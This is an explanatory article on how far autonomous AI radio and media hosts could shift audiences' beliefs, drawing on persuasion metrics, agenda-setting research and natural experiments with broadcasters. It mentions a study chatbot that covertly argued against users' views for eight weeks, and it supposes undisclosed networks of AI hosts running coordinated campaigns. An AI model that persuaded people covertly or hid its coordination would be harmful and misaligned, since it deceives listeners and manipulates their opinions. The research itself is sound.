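# How much persuasive power autonomous AI media personalities could hold

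## What an AI media personality is and how persuasion is measured

An AI media personality, or AI host, is an AI system that presents a continuing show, channel or account under a stable name, voice and manner. The host is autonomous when it chooses its topics, words and actions without a human approving each output. Such a host could stay on air around the clock and reply to listeners individually. The main question is whether it would shift its audience's beliefs substantially or only marginally. The evidence so far suggests that it would shift most listeners' settled political attitudes only marginally, but would have more influence over which issues they think about and what they believe about unfamiliar subjects. Substantial influence over a whole population would require an uncommon combination of a very large audience, long and regular listening, and little competition from other voices.

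The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists influence and manipulation among the malicious uses of general-purpose AI, and notes that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments. Many of those experiments test a short text or a single chat, however, so their results may not apply to a programme that people hear every day.

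### Degrees of automation

Radio stations have automated parts of their work for decades, and the label "AI radio" covers very different arrangements. Shimabukuro's 2026 survey of the field, written with ChatGPT's assistance, separates four. In the simplest, scheduling software plays songs, adverts and recorded links according to rules. In the second, a language model drafts scripts and a person reviews them before broadcast. In the third, AI presenters host whole shifts while human editors supervise the programming. The fourth and most automated uses an agent, which is a system with a goal, a continuing memory and access to tools. It chooses its own actions, such as picking a topic, speaking, answering a caller, buying a song or selling a sponsorship. Andon FM, for which the company Andon Labs gave four AI models a radio station each, fits this last category because the models had full control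 over songs, programming, finances and dealings with listeners, according to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*.

People in the industry use the word "autonomous" loosely. The creators of Odelia, a synthetic presenter on Israel's Radio Tel Aviv, call it the country's first autonomous radio host. But Odelia is not autonomous because, as Shimabukuro explains, a person reviews and edits its scripts before a speech system voices them.

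Regulation does not settle the matter either. Commercial radio stations in Australia must disclose when a synthetic voice hosts a regularly scheduled programme or a news broadcast, according to *New commercial radio code now in effect* (2026) from ACMA, the country's broadcasting regulator. The rule followed a case in Sydney in which a station used an AI-generated host for a regular music show without telling listeners, as the news agency AAP reports in *Artificial announcers to be outed in radio rule refresh*. Because the duty to disclose depends on the voice, a synthetic newsreader with a human editor would carry the same notice as an agent that runs the whole station.

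The degree of automation matters for persuasion because it determines who can stop a message and whether the host can converse with a listener. An editor can cut a line before broadcast, whereas only training and instructions restrain an autonomous agent. Researchers have measured some of the largest AI persuasion effects in conversations. Autonomy does not by itself make a sentence more convincing, since a listener who hears the same words in the same voice cannot tell whether an editor approved them. Studies of human presenters and supervised AI are therefore still relevant to autonomous hosts to some extent.

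### What a host might change in its audience

Suppose an AI host spends a month talking about a proposed road toll. Researchers could look for its influence in at least five places.

| Outcome | What a researcher would measure |
|---|---|
| Issue importance | Whether listeners name traffic or tolls among the region's main problems |
| Factual belief | What listeners think the toll would cost a commuter |
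| Policy attitude | How far listeners support the toll, from 0 to 100 |
| Vote or purchase | How listeners vote in the toll referendum, or whether they buy the sponsor's product |
| Trust in other sources | How far listeners believe the local newspaper's reporting |

Beliefs, attitudes and the importance people give to issues can change together. In a 2020 field experiment described in EGAP's *Priority Theme Spotlight*, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for 30 days, and found effects on all three. But one often changes without the others, so a large effect on one is poor evidence of a large effect on another.

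In *Facts, alternative facts, and fact checking in times of post-truth politics*, Barrera, Guriev and colleagues (2020) studied how French voters responded to misleading claims from the politician Marine Le Pen and to official figures about the refugee crisis. Fact-checking improved voters' knowledge but did not change their policy conclusions or their support for Le Pen. Official figures alone did not lower that support either. This seems to be partly because any discussion of immigration, accurate or not, made the issue more salient. A host could therefore help one side by keeping that side's favourite subject on air, even if the host lost every argument about the facts.

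Partisan news can change how much people trust the media without changing their political opinions. In *The consequences of online partisan media* (2021), Guess and colleagues paid Americans to change their browser defaults and the accounts they followed so that they would see more of either Fox News or the left-leaning HuffPost during the 2018 midterm campaign. The researchers found little evidence of any direct effect on opinions, but trust in the mainstream media fell in both groups and was still lower up to a year later. If the survey had covered only policy attitudes, it would have missed this change, and the exposure would have looked unpersuasive.

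Changing people's attitudes also seems to be different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to British adults about real petitions, then recorded both how much people supported the petition and whether they signed it. The two effects were essentially uncorrelated across 15 versions of the conversation (r = 0.05) and only weakly correlated across eight persuasion strategies in a second experiment (r = 0.18). These comparisons are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but other results also suggest that the effects are separate. Prompts that told the AI to supply information about the issue changed attitudes the most but had no extra effect on signing. Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly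 from people who already did.

### Percentage points and conversions

Most experiments on AI persuasion report a percentage point (pp) shift. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a typical example. Participants rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The pp shift is the difference in average agreement between the two groups afterwards, adjusted for each person's first rating. The control group is needed because people's answers vary from one rating to the next even when nobody has argued with them.

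A shift of 10 pp is a change in the average score, not the share of people who changed sides. If 100 listeners all rate their support for the toll at 30 and a month of programmes moves each of them to 40, the average rises by 10 but all 100 still oppose it. If they all start at 45, the same shift moves every one of them past the midpoint. The average also rises by 10 if ten listeners move from 0 to 100 and the other 90 don't change, and only in this case would it be fair to say that one in ten was converted.

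Coppock (2019), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues that people respond to persuasive information by moving in the same direction and by about the same amount. If so, a small general drift is more realistic than a handful of dramatic conversions, and the number who change sides depends heavily on how many stood near the middle. The AI in the dialogue experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues had an average effect of about 13 pp, yet 48% of the people who began as opponents of the stance ended up supporting it. (Some of them might have drifted across without any persuasion, so the 48% is not itself the effect of the AI.)

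Other studies report effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much opinions vary within the sample. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people who used a custom-built chatbot. For one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. That conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale. On a scale of 0 to 100, this is a shift of about 12 pp in average agreement. When the researchers treated one survey item as a yes-or-no ballot, the shift from the same conversation was 21 pp. Readers comparing results across articles should therefore check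 which measure each one uses. The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, or 1 pp on the ballot item.

### The persuasion rate

Economists who study real media audiences face a different difficulty. They can often see how a town voted, but many of its residents never heard the broadcast and many others already agreed with it. The persuasion rate corrects for both. In the version that DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, set out, it is:

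f = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

Here y is the share of people who behave as the message urges, and e is the share exposed to it. T marks the group or place that the message targets, and C marks the comparison group. The share who would have behaved that way without the message is y0. Researchers can rarely observe y0, so they usually use yC instead. The formula assumes that the share who act in any group equals the share who would have acted anyway, plus a fixed fraction f of the exposed people who would not have. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's and rearranging gives f.

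An invented example illustrates each term. Two similar towns, each with 1,000 voters, hold a referendum on a toll. Without an AI host, half the voters in each town would back the toll. Only one town receives the host, and 400 people there listen. In that town 540 people vote for the toll, compared with 500 in the other.

f = 100 × (0.54 − 0.50) / (0.40 − 0) × 1 / (1 − 0.50) = 20

Counting people directly gives the same answer. Of the 400 listeners, 200 were going to vote for the toll anyway, and the host persuaded 40 of the other 200. Those 40 people amount to a gain of 4 percentage points across the town, a gain of 10 points among listeners, or a persuasion rate of 20%.

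The persuasion rate can be much larger than the raw change in behavior. DellaVigna and Gentzkow report that door-to-door canvassing in New Haven in 1998 raised turnout by only 2.4 percentage points, from 44.8% to 47.2%. But the canvassers had reached only 27% of the households on their list, and the persuasion rate was 15.6%. For mailed cards with the same content, it was 1.0%. When nobody knows how many people saw a message, DellaVigna and Gentzkow assume that everyone in the target group did, which makes the result a lower bound.

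The formula can be wrong for hosts with a devoted following. Jun and Lee explain in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018) that the rate should leave out "preaching to the converted", meaning people who would have acted without the message. The usual calculation takes the share of such people from the whole population, but listeners choose their programmes and may differ from that population. If 300 of the 400 listeners in the example had already favoured the toll, only 100 would have been left to persuade, and the true rate among listeners would be 40%. If only 100 had favoured it, the true rate would be about 13%, but the formula gives 20% in both cases. Jun and Lee conclude in the published version of the paper that the common measure often overstates the true rate.

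### From one exposure to total influence

Neither measure gives a host's total influence. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) starts from the political scientist John Zaller's point that people must receive a message before they can accept it. Most experiments on AI persuasion pay participants to receive the message. A media host's total influence depends on reach (how many people hear it), the effect of each exposure, how long that effect persists, what the exposure displaces, and what opposition it meets. Reach, effect and persistence roughly multiply, so if any of them is near zero, the total is small even when the others are large.

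Covert chatbots struggle to get their message in front of people. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, four in ten people in the covert group never encountered basic income in eight weeks of chatting, even though the researchers tried to steer conversations towards economics. A host picks its own subject, so everyone listening hears about it. But it has to keep them listening, and people in the covert group became slightly less willing to go on using the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost $48 to $74, compared with $100 for conventional campaigning, but still judged conventional methods much easier to scale because campaigns know how to buy exposure.

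When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants after a median of ten months, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. In most cases, participants had had one conversation on each issue. An AI host with a daily show might renew the effect before it faded.

Someone who switches from a human talk-show host to a very persuasive AI host with the same politics may end up with the views they would have had anyway, a displacement effect that is easy to overlook. A rival host who argues the other side to the same people can similarly offset the AI host's influence.

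A marginal influence is a shift of one or two points in average attitude or vote share, which only a large study can detect and which changes an outcome only when the sides are nearly tied. The eight weeks of covert chatbot persuasion are an example. A substantial influence is a shift of ten points or more that is still there months later, enough to change an audience's majority view on a previously open question. By this standard, the effect of a single conversation with a persuasive AI starts out substantial but is marginal by the following year. The size of an influence also depends on whose average is measured. If 2% of a country follows a host, a lasting ten-point shift among those followers is substantial for that audience but moves the national average by only 0.2 points.

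## What agenda-setting and limited-effects research finds

Researchers once expected broadcasting to substantially influence almost everyone it reached. As fascism rose in Europe and radio spread through American homes, social scientists in the United States set out to measure the power of propaganda. They found the public surprisingly hard to persuade, as Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) recount in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*.

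Much of this work came from Columbia University, where Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues interviewed the same voters repeatedly during the 1940 presidential campaign. The Columbia studies found that the media had minimal effects on voters and mainly reinforced or activated attitudes they already held, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Mass Communications and the 1976 Presidential Election*. Joseph Klapper's book *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960) developed such findings into a general account, now called the limited-effects view. On this view, the media usually work alongside other influences, such as family and friends, and strengthen opinions more often than they reverse them.

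The persuasion rate does not count reinforcement, but a party still benefits when it keeps its supporters from drifting away. Most of the Columbia evidence predates the spread of television, and it mainly concerns single election campaigns. Iyengar and colleagues accept "minimal consequences" as a description of short-term exposure, but warn that repeated exposure may have substantial effects over a longer period.

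### Why messages change so few minds

One reason is selective exposure, the tendency of people to choose sources they already like or agree with. A host who campaigns against a road toll will attract many listeners who already oppose it, while the toll's supporters will mostly be listening to something else. *Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion* found that people also avoid news outlets they don't recognise. But when they do see coverage from unknown local or foreign outlets, it can influence them about as much as coverage from established ones, because they judge unfamiliar sources charitably and have relatively little trust in familiar ones. A new AI host would therefore struggle to attract listeners, but it might not need a reputation for those who tune in to believe it.

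Another reason is that many people get their political information second-hand. According to the two-step flow hypothesis, ideas pass from the media to "opinion leaders" and from them to people who pay less attention. An opinion leader is usually a colleague, relative or neighbour who follows the subject closely. Elihu Katz's 1957 review of the research, *The Two-Step Flow of Communication*, concluded that later studies had largely supported the hypothesis while refining it. The second step can strengthen or weaken a broadcaster's influence. A commuter who repeats the anti-toll host's arguments at work carries them to people who have never heard the show, but he might instead tell everyone that the host got the price wrong.

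John Zaller combined several of these ideas in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). His receive-accept-sample (RAS) model has three stages:

1. **Receive.** The more engaged people are with an issue, the more likely they are to encounter and understand messages about it. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give this as Zaller's first axiom.
2. **Accept.** People resist arguments that conflict with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict.
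3. **Sample.** When a pollster asks for an opinion, people average across whatever considerations come to mind. Recent ones come to mind more easily, as the teaching handout *Zaller's RAS Model* explains.

The chance that a message changes someone's mind is the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they accept it once received. Suppose that an anti-toll campaign reaches 10% of the least informed supporters of the toll, 50% of the moderately informed and 90% of the best informed. Of those it reaches, 80%, 50% and 10% accept the message. The campaign then changes the minds of 8%, 25% and 9% of the three groups, so it works best on the moderately informed. This invented example illustrates why the best and least informed citizens can both be hard to persuade.

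Reception is close to 100% among a host's regular listeners, so the same acceptance figures would make the least informed of them the easiest to persuade. According to *The RAS Model*, a paper that tests Zaller's model, the model predicts that opinion will polarise along party lines when two opposing messages are about equally visible, especially among the most politically aware. Two rival AI hosts could therefore leave the average opinion unchanged while driving their audiences further apart.

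In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012), Zaller maintained that the core of his model was sound but said his book had overstated how far political leaders shape opinion. Racism, fear of communism and hatred of taxes have played a large part in American politics, and leaders often cannot shift them easily. Zaller also discussed evidence from the political scientist Gabriel Lenz that presidents and candidates can get their supporters to adopt a position on a major issue, but that these supporters then give it little weight when choosing whom to vote for.

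Even people's tendency to repeat their party's position may be weaker outside experiments. Studies that use artificial news items commonly find that people follow their party's lead. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, found that party cues in real news coverage barely changed most people's policy views, perhaps because real reports contain more policy information and subtler cues. An AI host that told its listeners where their party stood might get them to repeat the position in a survey without changing much else.

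### Which issues people think about

Because persuasion seemed so weak, researchers began to ask whether the media instead influence which problems people consider important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw ran the first empirical study of this agenda-setting effect in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked 100 registered but uncommitted voters what they were most concerned about, regardless of what politicians were saying. The answers closely matched the previous month's coverage in the newspapers, news magazines and network television news available to those voters.

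McCombs reports in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media* that more than 300 published studies have since found agenda-setting effects. Researchers usually rank issues by amount of coverage and by public concern, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The vast majority of comparisons give a correlation of 0.50 or more.

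These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because many of the lists are very short. In a Japanese mayoral election, the correlation was 0.39 across seven issues, but a rank correlation on a list that short has to reach almost 0.8 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The direction of influence is also uncertain. Editors may cover crime because their readers already worry about it, or editors and readers may both be reacting to a real increase in crime.

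Experiments can separate these possibilities. Iyengar and colleagues invited residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch what seemed to be the previous evening's network news, but the researchers had removed some stories and inserted others from a television archive. They told participants the study was about how people evaluate news programmes, and nobody later voiced any suspicion of its real purpose.

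In the first experiment, in November 1980, 13 people saw four stories about weaknesses in American defence, totalling 18 minutes over four days, and a control group of 15 saw none. Those who saw the stories ranked defence sixth out of eight national problems at the start of the week and second a day after the last broadcast, while its rank in the control group stayed stable. In a second experiment with 44 people, defence rose from sixth to fourth among viewers of defence stories, and pollution rose from fifth to second among viewers of pollution stories. Eight stories about inflation had no effect, probably because participants already rated its importance at an average of 18.5 out of 20.

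These groups were very small, so the exact changes in rank are not reliable estimates of what a real newscast would do. But random assignment shows that the coverage caused the change, and the second experiment repeated the result for defence. People who raised more objections to the stories changed their priorities less (r = −0.40), and those who knew more about politics raised more objections. This fits Zaller's account of resistance. An AI host would probably have the most influence on the priorities of listeners who know little about politics, and on subjects that are not already everyone's top priorities.

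King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, tested the effect of news coverage across the United States. They recruited 48 mostly small news outlets, of which 33 took part in the main experiment. In each round, the researchers chose one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration or climate, and two to five outlets agreed on a specific subject within it and prepared articles in advance. The researchers then picked two consecutive weeks that they expected to have similar news, and randomly chose in which one the outlets would publish. They ran 35 rounds between October 2014 and March 2016, covering 70 weeks in total.

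On the first day after publication, the number of Twitter posts in the broad policy area rose by 19.4%. Over the week, Americans wrote an extra 13,166 posts, equal to 62.7% of a normal day's volume or 10.4% of a normal week's. The effect had fallen to about zero by the sixth day. The articles also drew 3,287 more people into the discussion on the first day. The balance of opinion in the posts moved 2.3 percentage points in the direction of the articles, although this could be because different people posted rather than because anyone changed their mind.

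This is a large effect for about three small outlets per round. But the experiment measured public discussion, and people can post about an issue without considering it more important than before. The researchers also favoured quiet weeks, when there was less competition for attention. Even then, a new episode of the television drama *Scandal* set off a burst of posts about a hundred times as large as the one the outlets produced.

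Heavy coverage does not always change priorities. McCombs's example is the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal, which dominated American news although most of the public rejected it as a basis for judging how well the president was governing. He explains such failures by people's "need for orientation", which is high when a subject seems relevant and they are uncertain about it. A host could talk about the road toll all month without making it a priority for listeners who never drive. In one comparison, the correlation between television's agenda and the audience's was 0.05 among people with a low need for orientation and 0.55 among those with a high need.

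Coverage can also change what people believe to be true without changing their opinions. Anand, King and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, worked with Focus Online, a large German news site, to show consenting readers either a true or a false story on its front page. Of the readers shown a true report that crime had fallen, 68.5% correctly said that it had, compared with 35.2% of those shown a false report that it had risen, a difference of 33.3 percentage points. When the same reports appeared as sponsored content from a site the researchers had invented, the difference was still 23.7 points.

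Neither version had a detectable effect on political attitudes or policy preferences, and experiments on unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap showed the same pattern. The 33-point figure needs some care because it compares two contradictory stories and readers answered as soon as they tried to leave the page. The lack of effect on policy preferences is not very surprising, because the crime story made no argument and the policy question was about facial recognition in public places, which is only loosely related to whether crime is falling. An AI host could make that connection explicit for its listeners. Still, the results suggest that an unknown host could mislead people about facts fairly easily without automatically changing their opinions.

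### Priming and framing

Making an issue prominent can change how people judge a politician, even if they learn nothing new about that politician. This effect is called priming. Iyengar and colleagues asked participants to rate President Carter's handling of defence and his overall performance. In the second experiment, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 among people who had seen the defence stories and 0.53 among those who had not. Defence seems to have counted for more in the viewers' overall judgement because it was fresh in their minds. The evidence was uneven, however, because in the first experiment the correlation between Carter's defence rating and his perceived competence was much lower among people who had seen the stories (0.03) than among those who had not (0.58).

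A host could help a candidate through priming, just by keeping a favourable subject on air. But this works only if listeners already trust that candidate more on the subject, so the host's influence depends on opinions it did not create.

Framing is about which aspects of an issue the coverage emphasises. McCombs treats it as a second level of agenda-setting, in which the media influence how important people consider an issue's attributes, as well as the issue itself. In covering the Persian Gulf War of 1991, for example, American television news emphasised military options, and people who reported watching more television news were more likely to favour a military solution over a diplomatic one. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because people who already favoured military action may have watched more. A host discussing the road toll could emphasise either the cost to commuters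 or cleaner air without saying anything inaccurate.

### What heavy viewers come to believe

Cultivation researchers study much longer exposure. George Gerbner and Larry Gross argued in the 1970s that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to see the world as television portrays it. Gerbner and his colleagues found that heavy viewers overestimated how common violence was and were more likely than light viewers to say they would be afraid to walk alone in their neighbourhood at night.

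The average association is small. Jamieson and Romer (2014), in *Violence in Popular U.S. Prime Time TV Dramas*, cite an early meta-analysis that put the correlation at 0.091. A later one, which combined 3,842 estimates from 406 independent samples, put it at 0.107 and found it stable over the decades. Suppose half the population holds a belief, and researchers divide everyone into a heavier-viewing and a lighter-viewing half. A correlation of 0.107 would mean that about 55% of the heavier viewers hold the belief, compared with about 45% of the lighter viewers.

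Researchers disagree about whether viewing causes even this difference. Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald found in Toronto that heavy viewing no longer predicted fear once they accounted for neighbourhood crime levels. Other critics reanalysed the surveys Gerbner's team had used and found that the effects disappeared once they controlled for demographic differences. People with low incomes, for example, may watch more television and have more reason to be wary of others. Gerbner's team replied that an overall average can hide real effects, because television may pull some groups towards a common outlook and affect others most where it matches their own experience.

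Jamieson and Romer avoided the problem of comparing different kinds of viewer by comparing years. They measured the violence in about 475 hours of popular American dramas shown between 1972 and 2010, and found that Gallup polls recorded more fear in years when television was unusually violent. This held even after they accounted for crime rates and for how much crime people thought there was. But television violence did not predict whether people thought local crime had increased. The dramas may therefore have frightened viewers without changing their beliefs about the world, which would contradict the mechanism Gerbner proposed. The analysis covers only 25 years of polling data, and something else that varied from year to year, such as crime reporting in the news, could explain part of the result.

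Even if the whole correlation were causal, it would describe the effect of watching television as a whole for years, and one programme presumably contributes only a fraction of that. Researchers also find a stronger association with total viewing than with viewing of particular genres, although the former has weakened over time. This suggests that cultivation depends largely on many programmes repeating a similar picture of the world.

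### One channel among thousands

Most of the classic evidence comes from media with very large or shared audiences. The voters in Chapel Hill relied on the same few newspapers, magazines and networks, and Iyengar's team edited newscasts that millions of people watched. A typical AI host would have far fewer listeners and far more competitors.

Agenda-setting can work on a small audience. Iyengar's participants watched in groups of five to ten, and a handful of stories was enough to change their priorities. But audience size limits how much a host can change a country's priorities. A country of 50 million adults might have 5,000 channels with 10,000 regular listeners each. If one AI host led an extra 20% of its listeners to name road tolls as a major problem, it would change the answers of 2,000 people. That is 0.004% of the country's adults, too few for any opinion poll to detect.

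A single host could have wider influence if other media took up its subjects. Vargo and Guo (2017), in *Networks, Big Data, and Intermedia Agenda Setting*, found that American online media in 2015 had very similar agendas, so having more outlets does not necessarily produce a more varied agenda. Online partisan outlets played a leading role, and *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* were more likely to follow them than to lead. King and colleagues' experiment also shows that small outlets can start a national discussion. But those outlets had established readers, promoted their articles through advertising and email lists, and published in groups. An unknown AI host acting alone would usually have none of these advantages, so its chance of setting a national agenda seems low.

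Many hosts that run on the same model could have much more influence. If 1,000 of the channels in the example all emphasised road tolls with the same effect, and no one listened to more than one of them, they would change the answers of 2 million people, or 4% of the country. The effects of even small channels add up when the hosts share a preference, but if each host picks its subjects independently, one will emphasise tolls and another school meals, and their effects on the national ranking of issues will mostly cancel out.

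It is far from certain that hosts on the same model would share such a preference. Their operators could give them different instructions and personas, and hosts that cover local news would have different material. A host that takes its topics from listeners' questions would mostly follow its audience's agenda instead of setting it. The outlets in the experiment by King and colleagues published on the same subject on the same day by agreement, and the researchers did not test whether uncoordinated outlets would have had the same effect. A common model might produce a weak shared tendency by accident, but one operator who controlled many channels could schedule a subject across all of them.

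That control could have less effect if listeners know about it. Researchers in Taipei compared voters' impressions of three mayoral candidates with local media coverage and found clear matches with two newspapers but no significant match with television. McCombs attributes this to voters knowing that the government and the ruling party dominated all three television stations. People might likewise discount a network of AI hosts if they knew that one operator controlled it. If the hosts had different names and voices and nobody disclosed the connection, listeners could easily mistake a coordinated campaign for several independent hosts who each thought the issue important.

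## How far radio and television hosts have moved audiences

Broadcasters have sometimes changed how large numbers of people vote, and in the worst case have helped cause mass murder. These effects are hard to measure because people choose whom they listen to. Much of the best evidence therefore comes from natural experiments, in which something unrelated to people's opinions, such as a hill that blocks a radio signal, affects who can tune in.

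### Fox News and the vote

Fox News, a conservative 24-hour channel, launched in October 1996. Cable companies in neighbouring towns added it in different years, and by November 2000 about a fifth of towns had it. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, compared how the presidential vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in 9,256 towns. The Republican share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in towns without it. Voting in the two groups had not diverged in this way before the channel existed. Nationally, the effect came to about 200,000 votes, which is small but probably enough to have decided the close 2000 election.

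The persuasion rate depends on who counts as a viewer. Having Fox News on cable raised the share of residents who had watched any of it in the past week by roughly 9 to 13 percentage points, but the share who had watched for a full half hour by only 2.5 to 3.7 points. If the first group accounts for the whole change in the vote, the persuasion rate was 3–8%. If the second group does, it was 11–28%. On the second measure, Fox News had a substantial effect on its regular viewers, even though it changed the vote in the average town by less than a point.

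Turnout also rose, particularly in Democratic-leaning districts, so part of this effect seems to have come from conservatives who would otherwise have stayed at home, rather than from people who changed their minds. Republicans also gained 0.7 points in Senate races, although Fox News did not directly cover most of those candidates. This suggests that viewers' general outlook changed, and not just their opinion of George W. Bush. If viewers had gradually learned to discount the channel's slant, the effect should have shrunk by 2004, but it had not.

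The main weakness of DellaVigna and Kaplan's study is its data on which towns had Fox News on cable. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) found that nearly 40% of the towns the study had counted as lacking the channel did have it. With more accurate data, the updated estimate for the 2000 election was 0.26 to 0.36 points.

Martin and Yurukoglu used a different source of variation, Fox News's position in the local channel line-up. People watch a channel more when it has a low number, and Fox News's number depended largely on which positions were free when a cable system added it. A channel number one standard deviation lower was associated with about 2.5 more minutes of viewing a week. Those minutes raised the Republican vote by 0.3 points among people who watched more because of the channel's position. The equivalent estimate for MSNBC, which adopted a more liberal slant from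 about 2006, was close to zero but imprecise.

They then built a model in which people choose channels that suit their politics, and the channels in turn shift those politics. In this model, removing Fox News from cable would have lowered the Republican vote share by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The effect grew because the channel gained viewers and became more conservative. The 2008 figure is very large for a single broadcaster, but it is much less certain than the estimate for 2.5 minutes of viewing. It extrapolates from modest differences in viewing to a country without Fox News, and nobody can observe what the channel's audience would have watched instead.

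### Radio in the 1930s and in Rwanda

Charles Coughlin was a Catholic priest whose radio programme combined populism, antisemitism and sympathy for fascism. He had 30 million weekly listeners in the 1930s, according to *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang, 2021). Wang compared places where Coughlin's signal happened to get through with places where the terrain blocked it. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to Coughlin's attacks on President Roosevelt reduced Roosevelt's vote share in 1936 by about two percentage points, according to *Tianyi Wang*, a Sciencenews.dk profile of the economist. The effect was larger among Catholics and persisted after Coughlin left the air.

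In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, Wang put Coughlin's persuasion rate at about 28%, compared with 6–20% in typical studies of news media. This rate is less certain than the effect on the vote because it also requires an estimate of how many people tuned in. Despite the size of his audience, Coughlin did not stop Roosevelt from winning by a landslide.

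German radio is an unusual case because the message reversed while most of the audience stayed the same. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared areas with different access to radio. It found that when the Weimar government introduced pro-government political news, the Nazi vote grew more slowly in areas with radio. Then Hitler became chancellor and the Nazis took over the broadcasts. Within five weeks, the study found, radio was raising the Nazi vote. Later broadcasts helped the party recruit members and encouraged people to denounce Jews.

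This shows that control of an established medium can influence people very quickly. But the Nazis were also arresting and attacking their opponents during those weeks. Comparing areas within Germany accounts for whatever affected the whole country equally, but the broadcasts may still have worked partly because listeners were already afraid. Nazi radio was most effective where antisemitism had historically been strong, and it reduced support for antisemitic policies where antisemitism had been weak.

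In Rwanda, the station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority before and during the 1994 genocide. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages whose radio reception differed because of hills, and used later prosecutions to measure how many people in each village took part. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the overall violence, to the station. The broadcasts increased participation in militia violence in villages with reception, which then increased it in neighbouring villages, and this indirect effect was larger than the direct one.

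In an early draft of the study, Yanagizawa (2009) modelled the broadcasts as a public signal about the value of violence. If this is right, some people may have joined the violence without hating Tutsi any more than before, because RTLM led them to expect that killers would be rewarded or at least go unpunished.

The 10% figure warrants caution. It is based on who could receive RTLM, and in a poor rural country many people within range may have had no radio or rarely listened to the station. The political scientist Scott Straus argues that the messages "take on significance only when situated in a broader context of violence". Good Authority, a political science blog, points out that Yanagizawa-Drott's method cannot disprove this. All the villages he compared were in a country where mass killing was under way or close, so the comparison does not show what the same broadcasts would have done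 in peacetime.

### What hosts tell their audiences and what they leave out

Most of these studies measure the effect of a whole station or regime. *Misinformation During a Pandemic* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2020) came closer to isolating the effect of individual hosts. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, Sean Hannity and Tucker Carlson, both on Fox News, hosted the two most popular cable news shows in the United States. Carlson warned his viewers about the virus from early February 2020, while Hannity dismissed the risks and only began to change his position in late February. The two audiences differed in how readily they took precautions, and areas with more exposure to Hannity's show had more cases and deaths.

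Hannity's viewers might have been less cautious anyway, so the researchers adjusted for measurable differences between areas. They also used an instrumental variable, a method that relies only on variation in viewing that should be unrelated to people's attitudes to the disease. Both methods showed an effect in the same direction. The extra deaths still don't directly measure how many viewers Hannity persuaded, because an infected viewer can infect people who have never seen the show.

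The two hosts had the same employer and broadly similar audiences, so party loyalty alone is a poor explanation for the difference. More likely, viewers had no settled opinion about a new virus and relied on a familiar host to tell them how worried to be. *Opinions as Facts*, a later version of the study by Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, also found that people across the political spectrum turn to opinion programmes over straight news, even when they could earn large rewards for learning facts. An AI host could therefore influence what its audience believes to be true even if it mainly offers opinions.

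Broockman and Kalla's experiment, in which they paid Fox News viewers to watch CNN, has the advantage of random assignment. The participants said they watched about 14 hours of Fox News a week, and 92% identified as Republican, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (2022). The researchers offered 304 people $15 an hour to watch CNN during September 2020 and quizzed them on what they had seen, while a control group of 459 carried on as usual. The paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*.

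These viewers learned facts that were inconvenient for President Trump, including that he did not meet the family of Jacob Blake, a Black man shot by police, when he visited Kenosha. They also became more likely to agree that Fox News would not cover it if Trump did something bad. But according to The Mary Sue, a culture website, nobody in the CNN group changed party, and the group's opinion of Joe Biden and the Democrats did not improve. After the payments stopped, most participants returned to their old viewing habits and the effects largely faded.

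Broockman and Kalla attribute the results to "partisan coverage filtering", which EGAP explains as networks choosing which information to report according to whether it helps their side. Viewers can get a distorted picture even if every report is accurate. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction notes that the researchers did not tell the paid group to stop watching Fox News, so the experiment may understate the effect of a complete switch. But a complete switch is rare without payment. Broockman told a conference covered by PolitiFact that partisan media are powerful partly because their viewers do not want to watch the alternatives.

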